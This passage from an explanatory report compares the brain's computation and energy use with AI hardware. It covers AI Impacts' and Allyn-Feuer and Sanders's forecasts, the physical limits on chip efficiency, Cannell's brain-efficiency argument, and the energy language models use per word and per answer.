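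Combining the extreme values of every input exaggerates the range, so AI Impacts also ran the calculation with a probability distribution for each input. The result was a range of −14 to 22 years, or −31 to 99 with a much wider set of brain estimates. AI Impacts weighted the narrower range at 60% and the wider one at 40%, and estimated a 30% chance that human-level hardware already existed, 45% that it would arrive by 2040, and 25% that it would come later. It said it was not confident in these numbers.

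An H100 in 2023 offered 2.5 to 3.3 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar of purchase price. That is six to eight times the level needed under AI Impacts' lowest brain estimate, and about a fifth to a quarter of the level needed under its highest. So after six years of progress, it was still unclear whether hardware had reached the required level. The best hardware in AI Impacts' 2017 range was already about as good per dollar as an H100, which suggests that uncertainty about prices accounted for a good part of the spread.

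AI Impacts concluded from the dates that if hardware matters much more than software, human-level AI should arrive within decades or should already have arrived. Since it had not yet arrived, AI Impacts took the result as some evidence against hardware being so important.

### Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's million-dollar hour

The most detailed argument for a late date is an essay by two people who work on AI. Ari Allyn-Feuer led AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in semiconductor physics. They wrote it for a contest in which Open Philanthropy asked how likely AI was to be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043.

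"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" divides the forecast into ten steps and gives each a probability, assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. The steps are inventing the algorithms (60%), finding a way for AI to learn faster than people do (40%), running it for under $25 an hour (16%), building cheap and capable robots (60%), producing enough chips and power (46%), and avoiding delays from regulation (70%), from caution prompted by AI itself (90%), from war (70%), from pandemics (90%) and from economic depression (95%). The product of all ten is 0.4%. The probability for running costs is the lowest, and it depends on a comparison with the brain.

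Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised the usual estimate of 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s by five orders of magnitude, to between 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP/s. Three of those orders came from the finding by Beniaguev and colleagues that imitating one cortical neuron takes about 1,000 artificial units. For the other two, they argued that a neuron also computes when it doesn't fire, so counting only spikes is like estimating the size of a file by counting its 1s. Since neurons can fire about 100 times a second, they counted 100 computations a second instead of one.

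They then priced it. An H100 rented for at least $4.76 an hour in May 2023, but they assumed $2.50 for a buyer on a huge scale:

10^20 FLOP/s = 100,000 H100s × $2.50 = $250,000 an hour

10^21 FLOP/s = 1 million H100s × $2.50 = $2.5 million an hour

These prices must fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 to reach $25. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set the requirement at a factor of at least 100,000, because they wanted the $25 to cover robot bodies and a share of the training cost as well as inference. They estimated that training would take 10^30 to 10^35 FLOPs. The lower figure is roughly what a 10^21 FLOP/s brain would do in 30 years, and that much computation would have cost about $700 billion in 2023.

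Electricity was another obstacle. They allowed 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and other equipment, so a million of them would use 1.4 gigawatts and cost about $100,000 an hour to power at seven cents per kilowatt-hour. Eight years earlier, Krauss had estimated a need for 10 terawatts, about 7,000 times as much, for what Sandberg calculated to be fewer operations.

Better hardware would close only part of the gap. NVIDIA's H100 chip offered 2.1 times the performance per dollar of its predecessor, the A100, after about three years, an improvement of 27% a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed 15 years for further progress, leaving five to manufacture the chips in bulk. At the same pace, performance per dollar would rise 38-fold in those 15 years. They expected a gain of between 10 and 100 times, and put the chance of a new technology replacing the transistor in time at less than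 1%.

The other three or four orders of magnitude would have to come from AI that needs much less computing than their estimate for the brain. They considered it entirely open whether AI would need so little. A machine answering telephones does not need a sense of smell or athletic reflexes, and it can work on words instead of raw sound and light. But early engineered systems are often inefficient compared with evolved ones. They therefore spread their probability evenly over ten possible amounts of computing, from 10^16 FLOP/s or less to 10^25 or more. If affordable AI did arrive by 2043, they were more than 99% sure that the reason would be that it needed much less computing than their estimate for the brain.

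### Checking the 16%

The table below gives the hourly cost for each combination of computing needed and hardware improvement, calculated from the price of $2.50 for 10^15 FLOP/s. Each row has a 10% chance, and each column's chance is in its heading. The probability of a cell is the product of the two.

| FLOP/s needed | No gain (2%) | 10 times (50%) | 100 times (40%) | 1,000 times (6%) | 10,000 times (2%) |
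|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 or less | $25 | $2.50 | $0.25 | $0.03 | Under $0.01 |
| 10^17 | $250 | $25 | $2.50 | $0.25 | $0.03 |
| 10^18 | $2,500 | $250 | $25 | $2.50 | $0.25 |
| 10^19 | $25,000 | $2,500 | $250 | $25 | $2.50 |
| 10^20 | $250,000 | $25,000 | $2,500 | $250 | $25 |
| 10^21 | $2.5 million | $250,000 | $25,000 | $2,500 | $250 |

The four remaining rows, from 10^22 to 10^25, never get down to $25. Adding up the cells that cost less than $25, row by row, gives

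9.8 + 4.8 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 15.6%

which rounds to the published 16%. The cells on the diagonal that cost exactly $25 add up to

0.2 + 5 + 4 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 10%

Counting them as successes raises the total to 25.6%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders appear to have counted them as failures, perhaps because their table rounds costs to one digit and shows $25 as $30. They put a question mark in the 10^16 cell with no hardware gain, but that cell accounts for only 0.2%.

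Neither total is clearly right. Each row represents a tenfold range of computing needs. If 10^17 is the top of its range, the cell marked $25 covers costs from $2.50 to $25 and should count as a success. If 10^17 is the bottom, the cell covers $25 to $250 and should not count. The row labels fit the first reading if a brain does 10^20 FLOP/s and the second if it does 10^21. One argument for the stricter total is that spending the whole $25 on inference would leave nothing for training or robots. A fair reading of their assumptions gives a total between 16% and 26%.

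Using 26% instead of 16% has little effect on their final answer, raising the product of the ten steps from 0.4% to about 0.6%. Even if running costs were certain to fall below $25, the product would be only 2.5%. The comparison with the brain supports their claim that cheap AI is unlikely by 2043, but the final figure is low mainly because of the other nine steps.

### What critics said

Critics thought the brain estimate was much too high to be a guide to AI. It implies 100,000 to a million FLOPs for every synaptic event, if there are 10^15 events a second. It also implies that the visual cortex does 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP/s, yet the image classifier EfficientNet-B2 needs only about 10^10 FLOP/s to classify images as fast as people do. To explain the difference, classifying images would have to be a hundred-millionth or less of the visual cortex's work. Either AI software is already far more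 efficient than the brain at some tasks, or the brain does far less useful arithmetic than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders supposed. Either way, a 10% chance that 10^16 FLOP/s is enough looks too low. Carlsmith thought even 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and an H100 supplied that for $2.50 an hour in 2023.

In reply, one of the authors denied that AI would have to simulate neurons precisely, and said that arguments about firing rates or smaller networks could easily persuade him to lower the brain estimate somewhat. He said that lowering it by one or two orders of magnitude would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%. This matches the table, where each tenfold reduction brings another diagonal of cells below $25 and adds 10 percentage points.

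The critics also objected to the multiplication. Almost any event looks improbable when divided into enough steps, and the steps here affect one another. Better algorithms, for example, would need fewer chips, making it easier to manufacture enough. A war over Taiwan might delay AI, but it might also lead governments to spend more on it. The list also has steps for things that slow progress but none for things that speed it up. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had anticipated part of this. They acknowledge in their essay that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer, but argue that each one already assumes success at the steps before it. They say their 46% for chip and power production, for instance, would be substantially lower without that assumption.

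Much of the remaining disagreement was about using AI to do research. The critics expected AI to automate research and development long before it could do every job, and then to speed up everything else on the list. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that this would help enough with hardware, because the energy use of transistors is already close to physical limits. The two sides were also partly answering different questions. The contest's definition requires AI to do nearly all human work, including physical work, at the price of human labour, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected AI to change the economy enormously before it met that standard.

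### The same formula with everyone's inputs

All these forecasts fit the formula T = log(gap) / log(yearly improvement factor), where T is the wait in years. The table gives the growth rate as the number of years a tenfold improvement takes, so T is that number multiplied by the gap in orders of magnitude.

| Forecast | Gap | Years per tenfold gain | Wait in years | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from 1999 | 10^6 | 3.3 to 5 | 20 to 30 | 2019 to 2029 |
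| Kurzweil, from 2000, without acceleration | 8 × 10^6 | 4 | 28 | 2028 |
| Grace, with Moravec's brain | 0.03 | 4 | −6 | 2009 |
| Krauss | 10^12 | 10 | 120 | 2135 |
| Krauss, with Sandberg's rate | 10^12 | 5.2 | 63 | 2078 |
| AI Impacts, from 2017 | 0.13 to 433 | 15.5 | −14 to 41 | 2003 to 2058 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, from 2023 | 10^4 to 10^5 | 9.6 | 39 to 48 | 2062 to 2071 |

Krauss measures the gap in watts, while the others use dollars. The formula gives the dates in the last row if hardware keeps improving by 27% a year and AI needs as much computing as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate for the brain. They didn't publish these dates themselves.

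To find out which input matters most, we can hold the starting price and target fixed and vary only the estimate of the brain's computing power. Suppose 10^15 FLOP/s cost $2.50 an hour in 2023, and the target is a worker's wage of $25 an hour. A brain of 10^16 FLOP/s then costs exactly $25 an hour at the 2023 price. Moravec's estimate is already far below the target. If hardware improves by 27% a year, Kurzweil's estimate reaches it in 2026, AI Impacts' between 2023 and 2038, the one implied by Krauss in 2067, and the larger of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's two in 2071.

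With the largest estimate of the brain's computation, 10^21 FLOP/s, the date also varies widely with the rate of progress. The gap closes in 2040 if performance per dollar doubles every year, in 2043 at Grace's rate, in 2071 at Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's, and in about 2100 at AI Impacts' slowest. These dates are far apart only because the estimate is so high. With Kurzweil's estimate of 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, the gap closes in one year at the fastest rate and in less than five at the slowest.

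The forecasts disagree mostly because they use different counts of the brain's operations. A tenfold difference in the count moves the date by only a few years to a decade or so, but the counts differ by a factor of more than ten million. Starting from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's date of 2071, raising the acceptable cost from $25 to $100 an hour brings the date forward by about six years, using Grace's rate of progress brings it forward by 28, and using Kurzweil's count brings it forward by 45.

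## How much more efficient can computers become?

Every forecast that puts parity with the brain years away assumes that hardware will keep improving at a steady rate. That rate has changed before, and physics limits how much hardware can improve, at least with today's kind of chip.

### Koomey's law and its slowdown

In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey cites a result he published with three colleagues in 2011, that computations per joule had doubled every 1.6 years since the beginning of the computer age. Looking separately at the years after 2000, he found that efficiency at full load had doubled only every 2.6 years.

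Koomey attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. Until about 2000, engineers could lower a chip's voltage whenever they made its transistors smaller. The energy a transistor uses to switch depends on the square of the voltage, so each generation of chips used much less energy per switch. But at very low voltages, transistors don't turn off completely and current leaks through them, so voltages have fallen only slowly since then.

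| What was measured | Doubling time | Gain in ten years | Years to improve 35-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers since the 1940s | 1.6 years | 76 times | 8 |
| Computers after 2000 | 2.6 years | 14 times | 13 |
| Fastest supercomputers, 2009 to 2019 | 2.1 years | 27 times | 11 |
| AI graphics chips, to 2023 | 3.0 years | 10 times | 15 |
| Leading AI chips, to 2024 | 2 years | 32 times | 10 |

The supercomputer figure is from Koomey's *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time*. The last two figures are from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. *Trends in machine learning hardware* covers graphics chips for machine learning in general, while *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) follows the most efficient chips and includes Google's own AI chips, which probably explains part of the difference between the two figures.

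Krauss forecast energy parity in 2135, assuming that efficiency doubles every three years. Sandberg used Koomey's original, faster rate and got 2078. At the slower rate since 2000, the same 40 doublings would take 104 years and end in 2119, so Krauss's assumption was closer to the recent record than Sandberg's.

### Performance per dollar since 2023

Performance per dollar is rising faster than performance per watt. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, after adjusting for inflation. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years and grows tenfold in just under six. Grace assumed a tenfold gain every four years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders saw gains of 27% a year in NVIDIA's chips, which is a tenfold gain every 9.6 years.

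The figure is based on the chips buyers purchased, so it rises when they switch to a better chip even if no price changes. Epoch AI found almost no improvement until the middle of 2024. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled as NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, grew to more than half of new spending. If improvement of 49% a year continued for the 15 years that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for progress, performance per dollar would rise about 400-fold, well above the 10- to 100-fold gain they expected. But the trend comes largely from one jump between chip generations, so it is weak evidence about the next 15 years.

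### Where the gains come from

Some of the progress comes from manufacturing. Smaller transistors need less charge to switch and sit closer together, which shortens the wires between them. When Epoch AI announced its hardware database, it put the growth in raw operations per second at about 20% a year, or sixfold in a decade. Specialised circuits and lower-precision numbers added to that growth.

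Manufacturing alone may not improve efficiency much more. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an industry roadmap in which the spacing of transistor gates shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, and the supply voltage falls from about 0.7 to 0.6 volts. Shortening the wires in proportion would reduce energy use by a factor of 1.26, and lowering the voltage would reduce it by another factor of 1.36, for a combined factor of 1.7, which is less than one doubling of efficiency.

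Chip design offers further efficiency gains. A general-purpose processor spends much of its energy handling instructions. AI chips reduce this overhead with tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers on a single instruction, but a lot of overhead remains. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 has 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip is used for 16-bit arithmetic, that is about ten times the minimum. Removing the overhead would make the chip less flexible, because the extra transistors let it run different programs.

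The remaining source of efficiency gains is lower precision, which means using fewer bits to store each number. Schoolbook multiplication combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so the size of the circuit grows with the square of the number of bits. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 4-bit multiplier needs at least 300 transistors. By the same rule, a 16-bit multiplier needs 16 times as many and a 64-bit one 256 times as many. Halving the number of bits therefore cuts the energy of the multiplication to about a quarter and halves the data to be moved. Chip makers can't keep halving for long, because AI chips have already gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and then 4, and each number takes at least one bit.

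### The gap today

If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, it manages

10^15 / 20 = 5 × 10^13 FLOPs per joule

How far computers are from this depends mainly on precision.

| Machine | Precision | FLOPs per joule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, whole system | 64-bit | 5.2 × 10^10 | 960 |
| KAIROS, whole system | 64-bit | 7.3 × 10^10 | 700 |
| LX2, chip alone | 64-bit | 8.7 × 10^10 | 570 |
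| H100, chip alone | 16-bit | 1.4 × 10^12 | 35 |
| Meta's MTIA, chip alone | 16-bit | 2.1 × 10^12 | 24 |

KAIROS, a small machine at the University of Toulouse, led the June 2026 Green500, TOP500's ranking of supercomputers by energy efficiency. The ranking measures speed with the same test as the main TOP500 list, solving a large set of equations in 64-bit numbers, and divides that speed by the power used. According to TOP500 (2026), the second-placed machine has the same design as KAIROS but is slightly less efficient because it is much larger.

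The LX2, a current chip, powers LineShine, the machine in Shenzhen that now leads the main TOP500 list. *TOP500 at ISC'26* (Cozma, 2026) gives the chip's speed as 60.3 × 10^12 FLOP/s at 690 watts. LineShine as a whole gets only 60% of that efficiency, because it also has to power its memory and network and doesn't reach its peak speed. The figures for the H100 and MTIA are the chips' rated speeds divided by their rated power, so they too would overstate the efficiency of a whole system.

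Most of the difference between a gap of 700 and a gap of 35 comes from how computing performance is measured, not from newer hardware. The sixth-ranked machine on the Green500 uses H100s and gets 6.8 × 10^10 FLOPs per joule in 64-bit arithmetic, a gap of 735 with the brain. Using the H100's best-case speed of 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which assumes 8-bit numbers and skips multiplications by zero, the gap is about 9. NVIDIA's B200 is newer, but the only B200 machine in the top 100 gets 3.1 × 10^10 FLOPs per joule in 64-bit arithmetic, less than most H100 systems. NVIDIA probably designed the B200 to prioritize the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

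A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant digits, which physicists need when small errors would build up over a long simulation. Synapses are far less precise. Estimates go up to about five bits, and Carlsmith allowed eight. The 35-fold gap at 16 bits is therefore a much better guide than the 700-fold gap at 64 bits, and may still be too high. At the rates in the table for AI chips, a 35-fold gap in 2023 would close between 2033 and 2038.

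FLOPs per joule also leave out how well a chip can supply its circuits with data. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that, by this measure, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth from buying more chips, but the difference suggests that newer chips have improved more at running agents than their FLOP/s indicates.

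### What physics requires

A switch that used only the Landauer limit, 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature, would be useless, because random heat would flip it half the time. The chance of an error falls exponentially with the energy E behind the bit:

error probability ≈ e^(−E/kT)

An H100 has 80 billion transistors and a clock that ticks 1.83 billion times a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch on each tick, that is about 1.3 × 10^24 switches a day. Keeping errors to one a day requires a switching energy of about 55 kT, or 2.3 × 10^-19 joules, which is 80 times the Landauer limit. Ho and colleagues put the energy of a switch in an ideal chip between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules. In present chips, switching one logic gate takes at least 10^-16 joules.

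Moving bits takes energy too. A chip signals a one by charging a wire and a zero by discharging it. The energy this takes is proportional to the wire's length, its capacitance per centimetre (the charge each centimetre holds per volt) and the square of the voltage. The capacitance per centimetre barely changed between 2007 and 2022, because narrowing a wire does little to reduce it and the insulation around the wire is hard to improve.

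In Ho and colleagues' figures for current hardware, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules, sending one bit across the chip takes 0.6, and fetching one bit from main memory takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore uses about 500 times as much energy as doing arithmetic on it. Chips reduce this energy use by using each fetched number many times. Even so, an H100 at full speed uses 0.7 picojoules per operation, nearly five times the energy of the arithmetic.

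### The floor for conventional chips

Ho and colleagues combined these costs to estimate the most efficient conventional chip that anyone could build. They considered 4-bit operations and gave each input a wide range. An operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors and charges as many wires, each 12.5 to 190 nanometres long, at 0.1 to 0.6 volts. They allowed the capacitance to fall to a tenth of today's. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives

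switching: 1.7 × 10^-19 joules × 300 transistors ≈ 5.2 × 10^-17 joules

wires: 6.3 × 10^-11 farads per metre × 4.9 × 10^-8 metres × 300 wires × 0.06 volts² ≈ 5.5 × 10^-17 joules

Wires and transistors thus use about the same amount of energy. Leakage was negligible in most cases. Ho and colleagues then drew the inputs at random many times. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 FLOPs per joule, half of what the inputs' middle values give, because in many draws either the wires or the transistors used unusually large amounts of energy and made up most of the total. The uncertainty is about a factor of five in each direction.

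Dividing by 16 converts this to 16-bit arithmetic and gives 2.9 × 10^14 FLOPs per joule, 207 times the efficiency of an H100. At the two rates for AI chips, efficiency would reach this limit between 2038 and 2046. The table shows what the limit would mean for several estimates of how much computing the brain does.

| FLOP/s for a brain | H100, 16-bit | Limit, 16-bit | Limit, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
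| 10^15 | 700 W | 3.4 W | 0.2 W |
| 10^16 | 7 kW | 34 W | 2 W |
| 10^17 | 70 kW | 340 W | 21 W |
| 10^21 | 700 MW | 3.4 MW | 210 kW |

If matching the brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, conventional chips should be able to reach energy parity with it, with a factor of about six to spare at 16 bits. Given the uncertainty in the efficiency limit, the chance that they can is roughly 85%. If it takes 10^17 FLOP/s, they reach parity only if 4-bit numbers are good enough, and if it takes 10^21, they never do. Krauss's forecast fails because, by Sandberg's reconstruction, it requires 4 × 10^19 operations per joule, which is thousands of times the 4-bit limit. Ordinary chips would not reach that even in 120 years.

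The estimate is generous to chips in one respect, since it counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit and leaves out trips to memory. It also covers only conventional chips, excluding analogue and optical computing, chips that compute inside their memory, and reversible logic, which recovers the charge from each switch instead of turning it into heat. Koomey's *Technology Review reported today on our computing efficiency trends analysis* cites a far larger figure from the physicist Richard Feynman, who calculated in 1985 that a 10^11-fold improvement was possible in theory. Koomey counted less than five orders of magnitude of progress since then, which would leave more than six, compared with the 2.3 orders that Ho and colleagues find for conventional chips. Nobody knows how to build practical machines that would achieve the rest.

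### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

In a 2022 online essay, *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argued that the brain is about as energy-efficient as a computer of its size can be. If he is right, computers would have used up most of their possible efficiency gains by the time they matched the brain. If the brain were a million times less efficient than that limit, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades after matching it.

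Cannell's first step concerns wiring. The essay treats a wire as a row of tiles about one nanometre long, the approximate size of an electron's wave, and charges the Landauer minimum for reliable signalling at every tile. That comes to 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometre at one volt, and a tenth of that at 0.1 volts with heavy error correction. The brain's fibres have a total length of about 10^18 nanometres (a million kilometres) and carry around 10 bits a second, so

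10^18 × 10 × 10^-19 = 1 watt

or 0.1 watts at the lower voltage.

The second step concerns synapses, which Cannell assumes multiply their input by a weight with 8-bit precision. An analogue device represents a number by a quantity of charge, which fluctuates at random, and reaching 8-bit precision despite the fluctuations takes about 100,000 charged particles. At 0.1 electronvolts per particle, a multiplication uses at least 1.6 × 10^-15 joules. For 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic events a second, that comes to 0.16 to 1.6 watts. Cannell points out that roughly 100,000 ions do cross the receiving membrane in a typical transmission.

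By this estimate, wires and synapses together need one or two watts. Cannell puts the brain's power at about 10 watts, so the brain is within about a factor of ten of the minimum. The essay estimates that graphics chips of 2021 used 30 times the brain's power for a similar amount of computing and could become 10 to 100 times more efficient. Conventional chips would then match the brain's energy efficiency only near their limit, or fall just short of matching it.

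Cannell adds that a conventional computer wastes energy by storing its weights far from where it does arithmetic. Moving 10^15 bits of weights over the three centimetres from memory to chip takes 3,000 joules, so doing it 100 times a second takes 300 kilowatts. The brain stores each weight in the synapse that uses it and sends only the neurons' outputs over long distances. There are about 10,000 times fewer outputs than weights.

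### Which steps hold up

The wiring step misapplies the Landauer limit, which is about erasing information. Moving a bit along a wire doesn't erase it at every nanometre. Cannell's figure of 10^-19 joules per nanometre agrees with real wires at one volt because of their capacitance. Half of 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre, times one volt squared, is also 10^-19 joules per nanometre. At 0.1 volts, however, the capacitance formula gives a hundredth of the one-volt figure, while Cannell's tiles give a tenth. At that voltage, a network of ordinary chip wires as long as the brain's fibres could carry 10 bits a second on 0.01 watts, compared with Levy and Calvert's estimate of 3.5 watts for long-distance communication in the cortex alone. Cannell also accepts that light could carry signals over long distances much more efficiently than either kind of wiring. The brain's wiring is therefore not close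 to a limit set by physics, though it may be close to the best that living cells can do.

The synapse step depends on assuming 8-bit precision. By Cannell's rule, each bit of precision removed cuts the number of particles needed by about a factor of four, so a 5-bit multiplication would need about 64 times less energy. A real synapse also fails to release transmitter about three times out of four, so it doesn't deliver an 8-bit result, however many ions cross when it works. More plausibly, the synapse uses 100,000 ions because it takes that much charge to shift the voltage of a cell much larger than a transistor. If so, the number matches Cannell's prediction by coincidence.

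The point about memory is sound, but the 300-kilowatt estimate is too high. Ho and colleagues' figure of 5 picojoules per bit fetched from memory is close to the 3 that Cannell uses. But a synapse receives about one spike a second or fewer, so a program that fetched each weight only when a spike arrived would need about 3 kilowatts. Or 1,000 copies of the same mind could share every fetch, which would take 300 watts per copy. These two savings don't combine well, because at any moment almost every weight would be needed by at least one of the 1,000 copies. Copies that learn different things also can't share weights for long. Keeping memory and arithmetic together, as the brain does, is a real advantage, and chips that compute in memory are designed to copy it.

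Another reply to claims about the brain's efficiency is that feeding a brain takes much more sunlight than powering a 20-watt machine, because crops store around 1% of the solar energy that reaches them, while a solar panel converts about 20%. This difference affects how much land each needs, but not how close the brain's own machinery is to a physical limit.

Whether the brain is near the efficiency limit for conventional chips depends on how many operations it performs per second. At 8 bits, Ho and colleagues' central estimate of that limit becomes 1.2 × 10^15 FLOPs per joule. A brain doing 10^15 FLOP/s would be 24 times less efficient than the limit, and one doing 10^14 would be 240 times less efficient. A brain doing 10^17 would be four times more efficient than the limit.

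Cannell's hardware forecast is better supported than the physics behind it. Ho and colleagues estimated the limit from the properties of transistors and wires, without reference to the brain, and also found only about two orders of magnitude of improvement left. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, conventional chips would need to become 35 times more energy-efficient to match it at 16-bit precision, out of a possible 207 times. By the time they stopped improving, they would be six times as efficient as the brain, or about 90 times if AI can make do with 4-bit numbers.

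## Do today's AI systems use more energy than a person for the same work?

Comparing operations per joule requires knowing how many operations the brain performs, and nobody knows that to within a factor of a hundred. AI systems can now write, solve problems and fix software, so researchers can instead compare the energy that people and machines use to produce the same output.

### Energy per word

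Olin-Ammentorp made this comparison with words. People in conversation speak about 200 words a minute, so

20 joules per second × 60 seconds / 200 words = 6 joules per word

Most people speak 100 to 300 words a minute, so a brain running on 20 watts uses 4 to 12 joules per word. The brain also sees, hears and keeps the body running during a conversation, but Olin-Ammentorp counts all 20 watts because a speaker can't switch those functions off.

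The energy figures for AI come from published measurements of 12 language models on NVIDIA's H100 and B200 chips. These models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and Olin-Ammentorp assumes two tokens per word. The models used clearly less energy per word than people.

Comparing single operations gives a closer result. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. In a survey of 170 AI chips, most fall short of even the lower end of that range, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approach or exceed it. Sharma estimates that the brain is 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude more efficient than current AI hardware. Much of the disagreement comes from how many operations each estimate attributes to the brain, since Sharma's range works out at 50 to 5,000 trillion per joule.

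### Why batching matters

To produce a token, a chip has to bring the model's weights from memory to its arithmetic circuits. When many users send requests at once, the chip can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them. This is called batching. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as

E(b) = (mb + k) / b

where b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy of fetching the weights, which all the requests share, and m is the extra energy each request needs. Suppose k is 30 joules and m is 0.5 joules:

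| Requests in the batch | Joules per token | Joules per word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.5 | 61 |
| 12 | 3.0 | 6 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

In this example, the machine uses ten times as much energy as a human speaker when it serves one user, and the same amount per user when it serves 12.

Measurements show a similar spread. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 27 billion weights on a server with two graphics chips. It used 29.8 joules per token when solving mathematics problems one at a time, and 0.92 when handling many short conversations at once. At two tokens per word, that is about 60 and 1.8 joules per word. The model therefore used ten times as much energy per word as a person when solving the mathematics problems, and less than a third as much when handling the conversations.

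Both figures cover the whole server. The graphics chips accounted for only 55 to 59% of its energy, so measurements of the chips alone, like those Olin-Ammentorp used, leave out a large part. Even with the whole server counted, 1.8 joules is below the 4 joules for the fastest speakers.

Larger batches make each user wait longer for the next token. A brain is efficient with a batch of one and responds quickly. A robot or laptop that serves a single person can't share its weights among many users, so the brain's advantage is likely to last longer on such devices than in data centres.

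### The brain's memory

Batching helps because moving weights takes a lot of energy. A brain has far more synapses than a language model has weights. Olin-Ammentorp assumes that each synapse stores 4.7 bits, based on how much synapses vary in size. For 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that comes to 59 to 590 terabytes. The largest memory among the 170 chips is 288 gigabytes, so storing that much would take about 200 to 2,000 chips of that size.

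A model with 10 billion 8-bit weights takes up 10 gigabytes. At the 5 picojoules per bit that Ho and colleagues give for fetching data from memory, reading all its weights once takes 0.4 joules. Reading the 59 terabytes of weights in a brain-sized model would take about 2,400 joules. If that model read every weight for every token, about 800 users would have to share each reading to bring the energy down to a human speaker's 3 joules per token.

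Language models are efficient per word partly because they are much smaller than brains. The brain can hold an estimated 59 terabytes, but a conversation or any other single task may need far less, and many large models use only some of their weights for each token.

### Energy per answer

Energy use is better compared per complete answer than per word, because people take much longer to work out what to say than to say it, and a model may write thousands of tokens that its user never sees.

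*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds. The measurement includes the AI chips, the computers that host them, spare machines and cooling, but not training or the user's own device. A year earlier, the median prompt used 33 times as much energy, or what a brain uses in 24 minutes.

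Other estimates are close to Google's. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates of the energy AI uses for various tasks. Five independent ones for an ordinary chat answer fall between 0.24 and 0.42 watt-hours. Much higher figures often come from tests without batching, which overstate the energy per query by 4 to 20 times, according to Microsoft's *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025). A chat answer is often a few hundred words long, which takes a person more than a minute just to say, so AI already uses less energy than a brain for this kind of work.

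Reasoning models narrow the gap because they generate hidden tokens to work through a problem before they answer. Bahi's central estimate for a reasoning answer is 4.7 watt-hours, with a range of 1.1 to 34 watt-hours. The central estimate equals the energy a brain uses in 14 minutes.

A mathematics competition allows a more direct comparison. Luo and colleagues tested their model on problems from the AIME, an American contest that gives students three hours for 15 problems. At 12 minutes per problem, a student's brain uses 4 watt-hours. When the model solved the problems one at a time, it wrote about 10,500 tokens and used 87 watt-hours per problem, 22 times as much as the student's brain. The busy server, at 0.92 joules per token, would use 2.7 watt-hours for the same number of tokens, which is less than the brain uses.

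That may understate the machine's energy use, because long chains of reasoning take up memory and leave room for fewer requests in a batch. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) reports one case in which a model used 2.1 times as much energy per token for problem solving as for conversation, with each task run at its largest batch size. Applying that factor gives 5.6 watt-hours, slightly more than the brain uses. So a well-used server and a student use roughly the same amount of energy on this kind of problem.

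### Do people and models find the same problems costly?

In November 2025, Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT published a study comparing how much effort people and reasoning models need for the same problems. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they gave both groups seven types of problem and recorded people's response times and the number of hidden tokens the models generated. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. The pattern also held between types, with arithmetic taking the least effort and the ARC challenge, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids, taking the most.

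Hard thinking barely changes the brain's power use, so a problem that takes a person ten times as long uses about ten times the energy. For AI, the number of tokens is a less reliable guide to energy than time is for people, because the energy per token varies 3- to 10-fold across models and settings, according to *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). For one model on one server, though, Luo and colleagues found that turning on the reasoning mode changed the energy per token by less than 1%, so energy rose in line with the number of tokens.

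The MIT result also concerns only relative effort. If the models had written ten times as many tokens for every problem, the correlation would have been just as strong, even though they would have used about ten times as much energy. We therefore can't infer from the correlation whether a person or a model uses fewer joules.

### Energy per agent task

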